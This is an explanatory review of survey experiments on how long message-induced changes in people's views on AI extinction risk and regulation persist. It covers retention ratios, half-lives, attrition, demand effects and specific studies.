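# How long experimentally induced shifts in AI risk attitudes last

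## How a follow-up wave measures lasting persuasion

Researchers usually use a survey experiment to test whether a message changes what people think about artificial intelligence (AI). They show some participants an article, video, talk or chatbot conversation about the dangers of AI, show the others nothing or something unrelated, and then ask everyone the same questions. These experiments show that a message can raise concern about AI or support for regulating it. However, most researchers measure attitudes within minutes and few survey the same people again, which leaves open how much of the change remains after days, weeks or months. This matters to anyone planning a campaign, because people rarely vote or respond to a public consultation within minutes of seeing a message.

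A computer randomly assigns participants either to see the message or to join a control group, which sees no message or an unrelated one. With enough participants, the two groups start out alike in age, politics, prior worry about AI and everything else, so a later difference between their average answers comes from the message. This difference is the treatment effect, and it is called the immediate effect when measured in the same session as the message. A follow-up wave is a later survey in which the same participants answer the same questions without seeing any new message. The original random assignment still holds, so comparing the same two groups again gives the treatment effect that remains. In *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, Coppock (2017) used this design for 18 experiments on political topics. Most participants spent five to ten minutes on a first survey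 containing the message and the questions, then answered the questions alone about ten days later.

Researchers who run AI experiments tend to ask people either how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, from 0 to 100%, or what governments should do, for instance whether they should license powerful AI systems. A campaign for regulation mostly needs to change answers to the policy questions, and risk estimates can shift for reasons that have little to do with persuasion. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott (2025), in *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)*, asked people in Israel whether the chance of a recession was higher or lower than a number randomly set at 10% or 80%. The question contained no information about the economy, but through what psychologists call anchoring, participants who saw 80% went on to give estimates 16.09 percentage points higher, on average, than those who saw 10%.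 About nine days later, a gap of 4.71 points remained.

An article that quotes an expert's 10% chance of human extinction could shift its readers' estimates in the same way, even if its argument convinced nobody. In the recession experiment, the shifted estimates also raised people's percentage forecasts of unemployment but had no detectable effect on answers given in words about national unemployment or household finances. A lasting rise in estimated AI risk is therefore fairly weak evidence of a lasting rise in support for regulation, so each outcome needs to be measured separately at follow-up.

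### Retention and half-life

Retention is the treatment effect at follow-up divided by the immediate effect:

R(t) = E(t) / E(0)

Retention is the share of the initial treatment effect that remains after a given number of days, and the percentage means little without that number. In an invented example, an article about AI risk raises support for regulation by 10 points on a 100-point scale. A follow-up wave 30 days later finds the article's readers still 4 points above the control group, so retention at 30 days is 4/10, or 40%.

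R can fall below 0 or rise above 100%. Psychologists once emphasized a "sleeper effect", in which a message does little at first and persuades people later, which would put R above 100%. But Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamic Persuasion* that later research has found this effect only in limited circumstances, so a figure above 100% is more likely to be noise than delayed persuasion.

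To get from one retention figure to a forecast, one has to assume a shape for the decline. The usual assumption is that the effect loses the same fraction of its remaining size every day, as a radioactive sample does. If h is the half-life, the time in which the effect falls to half its size, then

R(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

and taking logarithms and solving for h gives

h = t × ln 2 / ln(1/R)

In the invented example, t is 30 and R is 0.4, so h = 30 × 0.693 / 0.916, or about 22.7 days. This means that about 3% of the remaining effect disappears each day. If that rate stays constant, the effect falls from 4 points at day 30 to 1.6 points at day 60 and almost zero by six months.

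The same two measurements also fit a very different pattern of decay. Suppose 3.9 of the original 10 points never fade, while the other 6.1 halve every five days. After 30 days, those 6.1 points have halved six times to about 0.1, so the total is again 4.0.

| Days after the message | Constant proportional decay (points) | Fast drop, then level (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
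| 30 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 60 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| 90 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| 180 | 0.0 | 3.9 |

A researcher with only an immediate wave and a 30-day wave cannot tell which of these columns is right, because two waves give only one ratio. That ratio is enough to fix the proportional curve, whose only unknown is its half-life. The levelling curve has two unknowns, the height of the floor and the speed of the drop, and many pairs of values fit the same ratio. For example, a floor of 3 points also fits if the other 7 points halve about every eleven days. A straight line that loses 0.2 points a day and reaches zero on day 50 fits too. For a campaign, the choice of curve can matter more than the retention figure itself. A message sent six months before a vote has almost no effect left by the vote if the proportional column is right, but keeps well over a third of its effect if the levelling column is right.

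A third wave helps show whether an effect keeps fading or levels off. In an experiment with newspaper opinion pieces, Coppock surveyed participants again on day 10 and day 30. About half the effect remained on day 10. Constant proportional decay would have left an eighth of it by day 30, and straight-line decay would have left none by day 20. Instead, the day-30 effect was almost the same as the day-10 effect, a pattern Coppock compares to a hockey stick. This single experiment with written arguments shows that an effect can level off, but the effect of a news clip about AI may not follow the same curve.

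Coppock offers a plausible explanation of why an effect might level off, as a conjecture for longer studies to test. Coppock treats a survey answer as a weighted sum of the considerations a person has in mind. A framing message only raises the weight on an existing consideration. In Coppock's toy example, that weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then falls to 0.6, which leaves a third of the effect. An informative message adds a new consideration, with a weight that starts at, say, 0.3 and settles at 0.2, which leaves two thirds. On this view, new information starts with an inflated weight, and the effect drops early because that weight falls, even though people still remember the information.

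### The margin of error on a ratio

Retention is one uncertain number divided by another, so it is more uncertain than most readers would guess. Suppose the immediate effect in the invented example is 10 ± 3 points and the follow-up effect is 4 ± 3. Even that precision requires a fairly large experiment, with about 530 people in each group if answers have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 25 points. The two errors will be related because the same people supply both numbers. If their correlation is 0.5, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval for retention of about 14% to 66%, which corresponds to a half-life of roughly 10 to 50 days. That range assumes the shape of the decay curve is known.

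Published estimates of retention can have wide margins of error. Tappin and Hewitt, in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, told American adults where Donald Trump and Barack Obama stood on five policy issues and asked for their opinions again three days later. With 773 people completing both surveys, they estimated a retention of 48%, with an interval from 10% to 84%. Estimates are much less precise when the immediate effect is small, because retention is calculated by dividing by that effect, and dividing by a number close to zero can produce almost any result. One of Coppock's 18 experiments, which reminded people of their national or ethnic identity, has an estimated retention of 99% with a standard error of 114 percentage points, too large for the estimate to be informative.

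When the margin is wide, an effect that was statistically significant at first but not at follow-up has not necessarily disappeared, though researchers commonly conclude that it has. The non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with zero, and they may be equally compatible with no decline. Coppock gives an example from 2003, in which a message about special interests raised support for a bill by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. Ten days later, when only about half the sample returned, the estimate was 0.41 points, which did not differ significantly from either zero or 0.71. In the invented AI example, a follow-up effect of 4 points with a margin of 5 would have an interval from −1 to 9, which covers everything from complete disappearance to 90% retention. To show that an effect has vanished, a researcher needs an interval narrow enough to rule out any remaining effect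 large enough to matter. Coppock prefers to report the percentage that remains instead of a verdict of "persists" or "does not persist".

Pooling many studies reduces noise but introduces a bias. Analysts often plot each study's follow-up effect against its immediate effect and read the slope as average retention. Gilbert and Himmelsbach (2026), in *Why Fadeout is (Probably) Worse Than We Think*, show that this slope is usually too steep. If chance puts more worried people in the message group, the immediate effect comes out too large, and because those people are still worried a month later, so does the follow-up effect. This shared error makes the effect of the message seem to last better than it does. In data from 60 studies of programmes for children's cognitive and social skills, the ordinary method gave a retention of 43%. The estimate fell to 33% when Gilbert and Himmelsbach assumed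 that people's answers at the two times correlate at 0.5, and to 20% at a correlation of 0.9. The size of the correction may differ for articles about AI, but the mechanism applies to any follow-up of the same people. The bias shrinks in large samples. With a true retention of 50%, their formula gives estimates from 31% to 68% for studies of 50 people, depending on the correlation, and from 47% to 53% for studies of 1,000.

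The choice of messages also matters, because researchers look for ones with strong immediate effects to give the ratio a solid denominator. Coppock picked seven experiments for replication partly because the originals had found large and precise immediate effects, and Tappin and Hewitt chose their five issues on similar grounds. Both then measured the immediate effect again in new participants, which removes most of the luck in the original results, but the messages are still unusually strong. The problem is worse if a researcher tests ten AI messages, follows up only the two that did best, and uses their original scores as the denominator, because part of a winning score is luck. If the true immediate effect was 7 points and luck raised the estimate to 10, the decline looks steeper than it was, though less so if some of the luck carries over to the second wave. In either case, the number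 of points left after a strong message is a poor guide to what an average message would leave. The percentage left may generalize better, because larger immediate effects did not retain a noticeably larger share across Coppock's comparisons.

### Who comes back

Some participants never answer the second survey. This attrition can distort the estimate of retention even when the message doesn't influence who leaves.

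Suppose the AI article moved the full sample by 10 points but moved the people who later returned by only 6, perhaps because people who reliably answer surveys hold firmer opinions. If the follow-up effect among returners is 4 points, then 67% of their initial 6-point shift lasted. Dividing by the full sample's 10 points would wrongly give 40%. The recession figures above compare different groups in the same way, since the 16.09 points come from a first survey of 1,257 people and the 4.71 points from the 895 who came back. Their ratio, about 29%, is therefore only a rough guide. Coppock computes both the immediate and follow-up effects on returning participants alone, as do Tappin and Hewitt.

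This repair assumes that each person would return or stay away regardless of which group they were in. If the message itself drives some people off, the remaining groups are no longer comparable, despite random assignment. For example, suppose the AI article's effect has faded completely, so that both groups of 500 would average 50 points on support for regulation. If 100 sceptics in the message group, averaging 30 points, found the article irritating and ignored the second invitation, the remaining 400 readers would average 55. The researcher would see a lasting effect of 5 points where there is none.

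A high return rate makes bias from dropout less likely without ruling it out. About 91% of Tappin and Hewitt's participants returned for the second survey. Of the 92 people who dropped out after the experiment began, 63 had been in the control group for the foreign aid question and 29 in the group that learned the politicians' positions. Tappin and Hewitt thought this imbalance might well be due to chance. They reran the analysis without the foreign aid question, and separately with adjustments for participants' background, and got substantively the same results. Readers can make such checks only if a paper reports dropout figures for each group, not just the overall return rate.

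### Answers meant to please

Participants can often guess what a study is about. Someone who has just read an alarming article about AI and is then asked about regulating AI may give the answer the researcher seems to want. Coppock mentions this, alongside plain forgetting, as one possible reason why immediate effects are larger than later ones. If 3 of the 10 points in the invented example came from such answers, and had worn off by day 30, then the article persuaded people by 7 points, and the 4 that remain are 57% of that rather than 40% of the original 10.

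Waiting a month before the follow-up helps, since participants probably feel less pressure to please the researchers by then. Disguising the follow-up helps more, because participants who do not connect the two surveys have no reason to keep giving the answers they think the researchers want. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog describes an "obfuscated" follow-up, in which a different organisation contacts the same people for an apparently different reason. The second survey might have a plain invitation and a new consent form, with the AI questions placed among unrelated ones.

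People may also remember their first answers and repeat them, which would make an effect look more durable than it is. Tappin and Hewitt tested for this by asking a randomly chosen part of their sample for opinions only at the follow-up, so these people had no earlier answer to repeat. The effect among them was, if anything, slightly larger than among people who had answered twice, though the difference was well within the margin of error. For the same reason, Coppock changed the layout of the answer options between waves in some experiments and found that it made a negligible difference. Repetition from memory therefore does not seem to explain much of the retention that these studies report, at least over three to ten days.

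### Why before and after is not enough

Some studies have no control group and use a pre-post design, in which researchers ask the same people for their views before and after a talk or article and treat the change as its effect. This is often acceptable within a single twenty-minute session because little else happens, although participants may still change their answers out of politeness. Over a month, many other things can change their views, including the constant news about AI. People who signed up when they were unusually anxious will also tend to drift back towards their normal level of anxiety, regardless of the talk or article.

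Suppose a serious AI accident makes headlines between the two waves and raises everyone's support for regulation.

| Average support for regulation | Before | Just after | 30 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the article | 50 | 60 | 62 |
| Control group | 50 | 50 | 58 |

A researcher who has only the top row sees a gain that grew from 10 points to 12, a retention of 120%, and might conclude that the article changed people's minds lastingly. Compared with the bottom row, the effect is 10 points at first and 4 points later, a retention of 40%. If the news had been reassuring, the top row alone could have made it look as if the article's effect had vanished or reversed. A larger sample does not help, because the error comes from events that reach everyone.

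The measured effect can also shrink because the control group changes. Readers might stay at 60 for the whole month while the control group, hearing similar arguments elsewhere, climbs from 50 to 56. Retention is again 40%, even though the readers' average has not fallen. The article brought forward a change that would partly have happened anyway. To distinguish this from forgetting, researchers need to look at both groups' averages at every wave, as well as the difference between them.

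## News items and talks about AI extinction risk: what was measured and when

Several research teams have tested whether news items or talks about AI extinction risk change people's views. They nearly always asked their last question within minutes of the message, and many did not use a control group.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of threats to human survival, ran some of the first tests. In December 2022, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, its researcher Alexia Georgiadis recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Each of ten groups of 50 saw one article or video, such as a short Vox explainer or a clip of Elon Musk warning about AI. Before and after seeing the item, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. Otto (2023) reports in *Paper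 Summary* that the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

Georgiadis also asked participants to rank the events they thought could cause human extinction. On average, 40% of them ranked AI higher after the item than before, or mentioned it for the first time, with a range of 26% to 64% across items. This is fairly weak evidence of persuasion, because anyone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction will naturally think of AI when asked the same question again. Georgiadis also counted participants who moved AI down the list as showing no effect, so random changes of mind alone would produce a positive score. The average extinction estimate doesn't have this second flaw, because decreases offset increases.

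In April 2023, the Observatory ran a similar test on 350 Americans with seven news items and added a question asking them to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

| News item | Rise in average extinction estimate (percentage points) | Rise in average concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Time, article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on pausing AI experiments | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | 9 | 1.3 |
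| The Economist, on stopping AI "going rogue" | about 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News, video | about 8 | 0.7 |
| Time, article by Barten and Yampolskiy | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article | about 4 | 0.9 |

The items rank differently on the two measures. The Fox News video raised extinction estimates about as much as the Economist item did, but raised concern only half as much. The Observatory suspected that a few very large jumps had pulled up some of the averages, since the medians for CNN and Fox News moved less. It also suggested that people respond more to outlets they trust. That may be right, but with 50 people per item, chance could explain much of the difference between items. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, each average rise would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points, and even the gap between rises of 4 and 11 points could be due to chance.

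The same participants answered questions about a pause on training AI systems more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI*, the share who said that AI laboratories should pause for at least six months rose from 24% to 39%. The share who wanted the US government to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act rose from 22% to 35%. Participants' stated likelihood of voting in a referendum on a pause rose by up to 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. A campaign would care more about these answers than about extinction estimates. Part of these rises could come from participants trying to please the researchers. The Observatory acknowledged that it had studied only short-term effects and recommended studies that follow people over time.

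### The claim that about half persists

Otto says that the first test did not look at how long the effect lasted, but that in previous research "about half of the measured effects tend to persist over time". Otto cites no source for this figure. It may come from political research, since it resembles the results of Coppock's experiment with opinion pieces and of Tappin and Hewitt's study. It does not come from the 500 people who saw the AI items, because Georgiadis measured their views only on the day they saw them.

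Taken at face value, the claim means that 3.4 of the 6.8 points would last, leaving the average extinction estimate at about 17%. That would require several conditions to hold.

A claim that the effect fades "over time" needs a number. If the effect halves every ten days, for example, less than 1 point remains after a month.

The articles and videos would also need to have caused the entire 6.8-point rise, which a test without a control group cannot show. If the average would have risen by 2 points anyway, the effect was 4.8 points, and half of that is 2.4.

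Asking people the same question twice may well change their answers in unexpected ways. In 2024, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* described four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, read one short argument, and estimated it again. In the first poll, many more people lowered their estimates than raised them. AI Impacts calls the polls small and scrappy, so they do not show that arguments for AI risk backfire, but they make it harder to assume that a message caused a before-and-after change of a few points.

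A further condition is that extinction estimates last as long as opinions about policy, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. In the comments on *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the author says that many people asked for an extinction probability "would just give a number", sometimes a high one, even if they did not see AI as an extinction threat. A number that someone makes up on the spot may not last as long as an opinion about a familiar policy. The shift in people's recession estimates, for example, had mostly faded after nine days.

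However, the argument that AI could cause extinction was probably new to most participants in 2022, when only about 7% of them named AI unprompted. Coppock conjectures that the effects of new information last longer than those of a reminder of something people already know. If so, the estimate of half might be too low.

Retention varied widely in later experiments on other political topics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to a chatbot remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the share left at follow-up was 14% for AI and 5% for human persuaders. If these percentages applied to the Observatory's items, between 0.3 and 2.9 points would remain. Keeping "about half" of the effect is therefore possible for the first week or two after an article about AI risk, but it looks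 optimistic for a campaign whose vote is months away.

### A talk at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

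*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of attendees at the start and end of an evening event. Attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys.

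The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares summarise as a rise from 50% to 70%. This overstates the shift, because with ranges this wide, a few people crossing a boundary can move the median by 20 points. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their answer, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

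| Familiarity with the topic before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who knew less about the topic changed their views more. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to persuade the general public, most of whom know little about it. But the groups are small, and the result for experts comes from only two people. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior familiarity only after the event. People who had just learned a lot may have underestimated how much they had known before, which would exaggerate the pattern.

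The audience was also unusual, because its members had chosen to spend an evening hearing that AI might kill everyone. Before the event, 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll that used the same wording. After the event, 96% of the audience agreed, and the share who strongly agreed had risen from 73% to 85%. Kestin and Soares did not ask about a pause or any particular law.

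Attendees' average confidence in their estimates rose from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and those who changed their estimates tended to gain more confidence. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. They may be right, and people may hold on longer to views they feel sure of. But attendees may also simply have felt surer after an hour with a confident speaker, and Kestin and Soares note that attendees may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk. A survey a month later would help distinguish these explanations, but they did not run one, and it would now be hard to find the same people because the polling was anonymous and they collected no personal details.

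### Randomized tests, and one return visit without a control group

An even simpler method is to ask people whether a message changed their minds. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson had 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family, each read one of four short texts about AI risk. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and 81% said they were more supportive of regulating AI. Wilson assigned the texts at random, but had no comparison group that read nothing or something unrelated. The answer options were also unbalanced, with three degrees of "more concerned" and only one "less concerned". People are not always good judges of what has changed their minds, so these percentages are weak evidence of how far anyone's views moved.

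*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three randomized experiments from 2024, with 10,800 participants in total, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, while a control group saw no headlines. The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. These effects are modest, but reading headlines is much less exposure than reading a full article or attending an evening event with Soares. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi report no later survey.

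*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports an experiment that Johanna ran for a master's dissertation at Oxford. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about AI risk, which were frightening, hopeful or a mixture of the two. The frightening article raised perceived risk and support for a six-month pause the most. In the control group, 2% of people rated the risk of an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction as "extremely high", compared with 9% of those who read the frightening article. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no statistically significant differences between them.

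Johanna's experiment comes closest to what a campaign would want, since it had a control group and participants were asked about both regulation and a pause. Johanna also found that people who read the frightening or hopeful article were more likely to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. She does not mention checking later whether they did, and she describes the work as "highly imperfect", partly because she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

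Searches of preprints, PubMed and the wider web up to December 2026 found no randomized experiment that gave people a message about catastrophic AI risk and later asked the same people again about extinction, a pause or regulation. The searches were not exhaustive and did not cover news archives, so such a study may exist, particularly since advocacy groups often keep their message tests private. The published tests that turned up report only immediate effects.

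The nearest thing to a follow-up comes from Vael Gates's interviews with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates asked what they thought of arguments that highly intelligent systems might not do what their designers intended or might resist being shut off. Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of them a yes-or-no question, and 82 replied. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* quotes the question as "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?" *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that 51% said yes, and 15% said the interview had led them to do something new at work.

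The 51% is the share of researchers who said their beliefs had changed. It does not measure how much of any change remained, so it does not support the claim that about half of an effect persists. The figure would be the same if each of those researchers had kept only a tiny part of their original shift. The question also did not specify the direction of the change, so a researcher who came away thinking the arguments were weak could have answered yes. There was no control group.

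About 95% of the researchers answered the follow-up emails, which suggests that people will come back after a long one-to-one conversation. So the lack of follow-up in this field is probably not because participants cannot be reached. Survey companies can also invite the same people back, as the political experiments show.

### What the awareness counts measure

The Existential Risk Observatory has also tracked public awareness of AI extinction risk by asking Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. It counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers as aware. The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a share of 34% in a fifth survey in 2026.

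These figures do not show that messages about AI risk have a lasting effect, because the surveys do not follow the same people or record who saw which article or video. The Observatory collected the first two figures in the media tests described above, before participants saw any of its chosen items, so those items cannot have produced the figures. The later surveys do not show how the attitudes of people who saw the items changed afterwards.

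Awareness can also rise while every individual message fades quickly. Suppose that each month's news puts AI on the list for an extra u percent of the public, and that a share r of those who were aware a month ago would still name it today. If both stay constant, awareness settles at

A = u / (1 − r)

If only a quarter of people still name AI a month later (r = 0.25), awareness is 7% when the news adds 5.25 points a month and 24% when it adds 18. Under these assumptions, most people forget within a month, and awareness rises only because the amount of news keeps increasing. The rise from 7% to 24% over three years fits equally well if nobody ever forgets and the news adds only about half a point a month. The difference matters greatly for a campaign, because awareness would collapse soon after coverage stopped in the first case but stay at the same level in the second.

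The counts are also rough. Otto says that some participants do not take the questions seriously and that 24% is not very meaningful by itself. With about 300 people per survey, the rise from 12% to 15% could be due to chance, but the rise from 24% to 34% probably is not. The Observatory's personal impression is that faster progress in AI and a summer of news about AI systems going rogue may explain the latest increase.

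Without a control group, researchers can mistake background change, such as the rise of about 5 points between December 2022 and April 2023, for a lasting effect.

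## Expert comments about AI, remembered four to seven days later

Yotam Margalit of King's College London and Shir Raviv of Tel Aviv University ran an AI experiment with both a control group and a follow-up survey. It was about whether algorithms should make public decisions, such as who gets food stamps or where police patrol, rather than about extinction. In February 2023, they hired American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and had some of them read expert comments about AI. Four to seven days later, an apparently unrelated employer surveyed 1,502 of the workers. Those who had read mostly favourable comments were still more willing than the control group to let algorithms make such decisions.

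The experiment had three waves. In the first, workers answered a survey on social issues, including questions about replacing officials with algorithms. Three days later, they received an invitation to a paid task in which they rated the tone of eight comments. Each worker was randomly assigned comments about either AI or the future of fashion. Of the eight AI comments, either seven were favourable and one critical, or the reverse. One favourable comment suggested that AI might judge more consistently than people, who get tired or emotional. One critical comment warned that a system could discriminate by race without using any data on race, because it would still use things like employment history. Workers then chose the most persuasive comment and explained their choice.

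The plan that the researchers registered before collecting data, *The Evolving Politics of using AI-based Algorithms in Public Policy* (2023), lists four attitude questions for the end of this task and eight for the third wave. The third wave came days after the task, although King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) gives the timing as "weeks later".

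### What was left after several days

Margalit and Raviv combined the eight answers into an index of support for using algorithms. In the third wave, workers who had read mostly favourable comments about AI scored 0.043 to 0.045 points higher than those who had read about fashion. The researchers describe the index as standardized, but their estimates are too precise for it to have a standard deviation of 1, so the difference can't be read as only about 4% of a standard deviation.

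A rough calculation shows why. In another comparison using the same index, a difference of 0.010 points has a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 1.351. The standard error is therefore about 0.0074. With 1,502 people split into two equal groups, the standard error is roughly

SE = 2s / √1502

where s is the spread in people's answers that their earlier answers and background do not explain. This makes s about 0.14. If people's answers before and after correlate at 0.7, which seems plausible, the whole index has a standard deviation of about 0.2. The favourable comments then moved it by roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. An effect of that size would put the average reader of those comments ahead of about 58% of the control group, which is modest but large enough for a campaign to care about.

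The effect varied a lot between decisions. Support for using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction was 12 percentage points higher after favourable comments than in the control group, and 8 points lower after critical ones. Workers also changed their views on using AI to allocate food stamps and place homeless shelters. Effects on other questions are probably smaller than 12 points, since the researchers chose this example from eight decisions to illustrate a substantial change.

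The comments had little effect on views about parole or restraining orders, where workers had opposed algorithms most strongly from the start. Margalit and Raviv suggest that people want a human involved when a decision could do irreversible harm to someone, and that such views are harder to shift.

Favourable comments raised support even among workers who had started out sceptical of algorithms. This is some evidence against the idea, which the researchers had set out in advance as a possibility, that people only accept information that fits what they already believe. Critical comments had a weaker effect overall. They mainly lowered support among workers who had been favourable and barely moved those who were already sceptical. The results were similar when the researchers left out the most opposed and most supportive tenths of the sample, so the weak effect on sceptics does not seem to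 come only from people whose support was already too low to fall further.

For a campaign about the dangers of AI, the critical comments are the closer comparison, so the headline result may be too encouraging. But such campaigns usually aim to raise support for regulation, whereas participants here answered questions about whether an algorithm should replace an official. Someone who read about racial bias could want stricter regulation of an algorithm without wanting to scrap it.

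Margalit and Raviv also checked whether the effect came simply from cheerful reading putting people in a better mood. Favourable predictions about fashion did not raise support for algorithms, and the AI comments did not change views on background checks for gun buyers or quotas for women on company boards. The effect therefore seems to come from the comments' claims about AI.

### Disguised surveys and missing workers

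The design gave workers little reason to choose answers that would please the researchers. The first survey contained many unrelated questions. Workers saw the comments as part of a paid job, and *The Effect of Algorithmic Management on Work Performance* (2023), the plan for a companion study using the same task, says that workers should rate the fashion comments without considering their personal views. For the third wave, Margalit and Raviv used a different employer name and screen design, and did not mention the earlier job. Some workers may still have made the connection, but to please the researchers they would have had to recognise a disguised survey several days later and guess which answers were wanted. Politeness is therefore a much less likely explanation here than in the before-and-after tests of extinction messages.

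Lost participants are a bigger concern. Of the 2,375 workers the researchers invited to do the task, 1,502 (63%) completed the final survey. But everyone received the same invitation, and workers saw nothing about their assignment until they clicked the invitation, so those who ignored it cannot have been reacting to the comments. Their absence makes the sample less representative but does not unbalance the groups.

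Workers who left after the task could have made the groups less comparable. To check how much this might matter, Margalit and Raviv filled in the missing final answers in two ways. They first used these workers' scores from the original survey, as if the comments had changed nothing, and then their scores from right after the task, as if any change had lasted completely. The main findings held under both assumptions.

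The first assumption accounts for irritated sceptics who refuse to come back. In the earlier invented example, assigning the 100 missing sceptics their original score of 30 lowers the message group's average from 55 to 50, and the false effect disappears.

The true effect could be smaller than either estimate if some workers turned against algorithms after the task and then skipped the last survey. But there is no particular reason to expect this after a short job rating comments, so dropout probably does not explain the result.

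### Why there is no decay rate

Part of the effect lasted several days, but the experiment does not show how quickly it was fading. The main article does not report the comments' immediate effect, so readers cannot calculate from the article what share of it remained. Without that number, it is hard to predict how much would remain after a month.

Suppose the effect was 0.044 points after 5.5 days, the middle of the follow-up period, and that it fades at a constant proportional rate.

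| Assumed immediate effect | Retention at 5.5 days | Half-life | Predicted effect at 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050 points | 88% | about 30 days | 0.025 points |
| 0.088 points | 50% | 5.5 days | 0.002 points |

The published follow-up result fits both rows equally well, although the predicted effect after a month is about twelve times as large in the first row as in the second. The result also fits an effect that drops quickly and then levels off, in which case most of the 0.044 points could remain after 30 days.

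Margalit and Raviv asked some attitude questions right after the task and have posted their data, so another researcher could probably calculate retention. The calculation should use only the questions asked both times, because a difference between a four-question index and an eight-question one could reflect the change in questions rather than a change in people's views. Even then, the retention ratio would have a wide margin of error, and a single follow-up could not show whether the decline levels off.

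### Working for an algorithm

The same experiment tested whether people change their minds about algorithms after an algorithm makes a decision about them. Some workers learned that an algorithm had assigned their task, and others that a member of the human resources team had. The researchers also told some workers that they had qualified for the better-paid version of the job and others that they had not, although everyone did the same work.

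Being managed by an algorithm had no detectable effect on support for using algorithms in public policy, with estimates of 0.001 to 0.010 points in the follow-up survey. Being turned down for the better job by an algorithm made no detectable difference either. The researchers had also found no effects right after the task, so none had faded by the follow-up. With only the later survey, they could not have told whether an effect had disappeared or had never existed.

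When the researchers asked who had assigned the task, 73% of workers assigned by the algorithm named it, compared with 10% of those assigned by a person. Workers assigned by the algorithm were also less satisfied and put in less effort. They seem to have seen the experience as specific to that job, whereas the comments gave them reasons that applied to government more broadly. This suggests that a vivid experience with AI does not necessarily help a policy campaign more than a few short written arguments.

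### How far the result applies to AI risk

This experiment measured which policies people said they would support, which is closer to what a campaign wants to change than their estimate of the chance of extinction. But the comments discussed familiar concerns such as accuracy and discrimination. Among workers who read critical comments, about a quarter named one about racial discrimination or unfairness as the most persuasive. The argument that future AI systems might escape human control relies on less familiar reasoning, and people may remember it less well. Its effect could also last longer, if Coppock is right that new information has a more lasting effect than a reminder of what people already know.

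The experiment may overstate what the same comments would achieve now. Only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier. Someone who has since used chatbots and followed arguments about AI in the news probably already knows some of what the comments would tell them. Margalit and Raviv also found no significant difference between Democrats' and Republicans' views on the policy questions, and they warn that people may become less open to new information if AI becomes a partisan issue.

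Workers also read the comments more closely than most people read a campaign message, because they had to judge each comment's tone and explain which one had persuaded them. Putting an argument into their own words may have helped them remember it. An advertisement that people scroll past would probably have a smaller initial effect, and less of that effect would remain a week later.

### Experiments on AI and jobs

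Many researchers have tested how hearing that AI may take jobs affects what people want governments to do. Searches up to December 2026 found no such experiment that surveyed the same people again later. Most of the studies found, including some with much larger samples than Margalit and Raviv's, used a single survey.

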